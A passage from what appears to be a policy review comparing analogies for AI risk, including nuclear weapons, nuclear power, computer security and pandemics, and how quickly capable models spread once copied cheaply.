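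*Today's AI Threat* (2024), from CISAC, Stanford University's security centre, questions the assumption that harm from AI would be sudden. It considers the immediate effects of a nuclear attack a misleadingly simple model for AI and prefers the comparison with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation, and fake images and recordings. If this is right, the destructive ceiling is the wrong attribute to measure, because each use does little harm and the danger comes from the combined effect of millions of uses.

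Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mostly hurts people nearby, so governments had good reason to insist on safety. For deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor use computer security as the comparison. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on defences such as email filters and secure browsers instead of trying to build a model that nobody can misuse.

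None of these works estimates an interaction, but each has implications for one.

| View | Donors it suggests | Implied interaction between destructive power and cheap copying |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Large, unless governments control chips and weights |
| *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* | Cryptography for the spread, weapons for the harm | Large, because AI can help attackers more than encryption does |
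| Klyman and Piliero | Biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space | Large, but agreements on how states behave could reduce it |
| CISAC | Disruptions that spread through whole societies | Hard to define, because the harm does not come from single uses |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nuclear power and computer security | Small where defences improve in time |

*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* and Kapoor and Narayanan's essay both expect AI to be hard to contain. *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* bases this partly on the failure of controls on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, that its core techniques are well known and that open-weight models are only months behind the leading models. The essays disagree less about how cheaply AI can be copied than about what happens afterwards. *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* expects cheap weapons to follow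 unless governments step in, while Kapoor and Narayanan think society can adapt if governments invest in defences.

The history of malware supports the more hopeful view of cyberattacks, though it included a damaging period of adjustment. It is weaker evidence about pathogens, because defences against them take longer to produce. A software company can issue an urgent patch within days, but after the coronavirus's genome was published in 2020, about 11 months passed before a Western country first authorised a fully tested vaccine. If a leading AI model could help someone start a pandemic, recent lags suggest that an equally capable model might be free to download three to seven months later.
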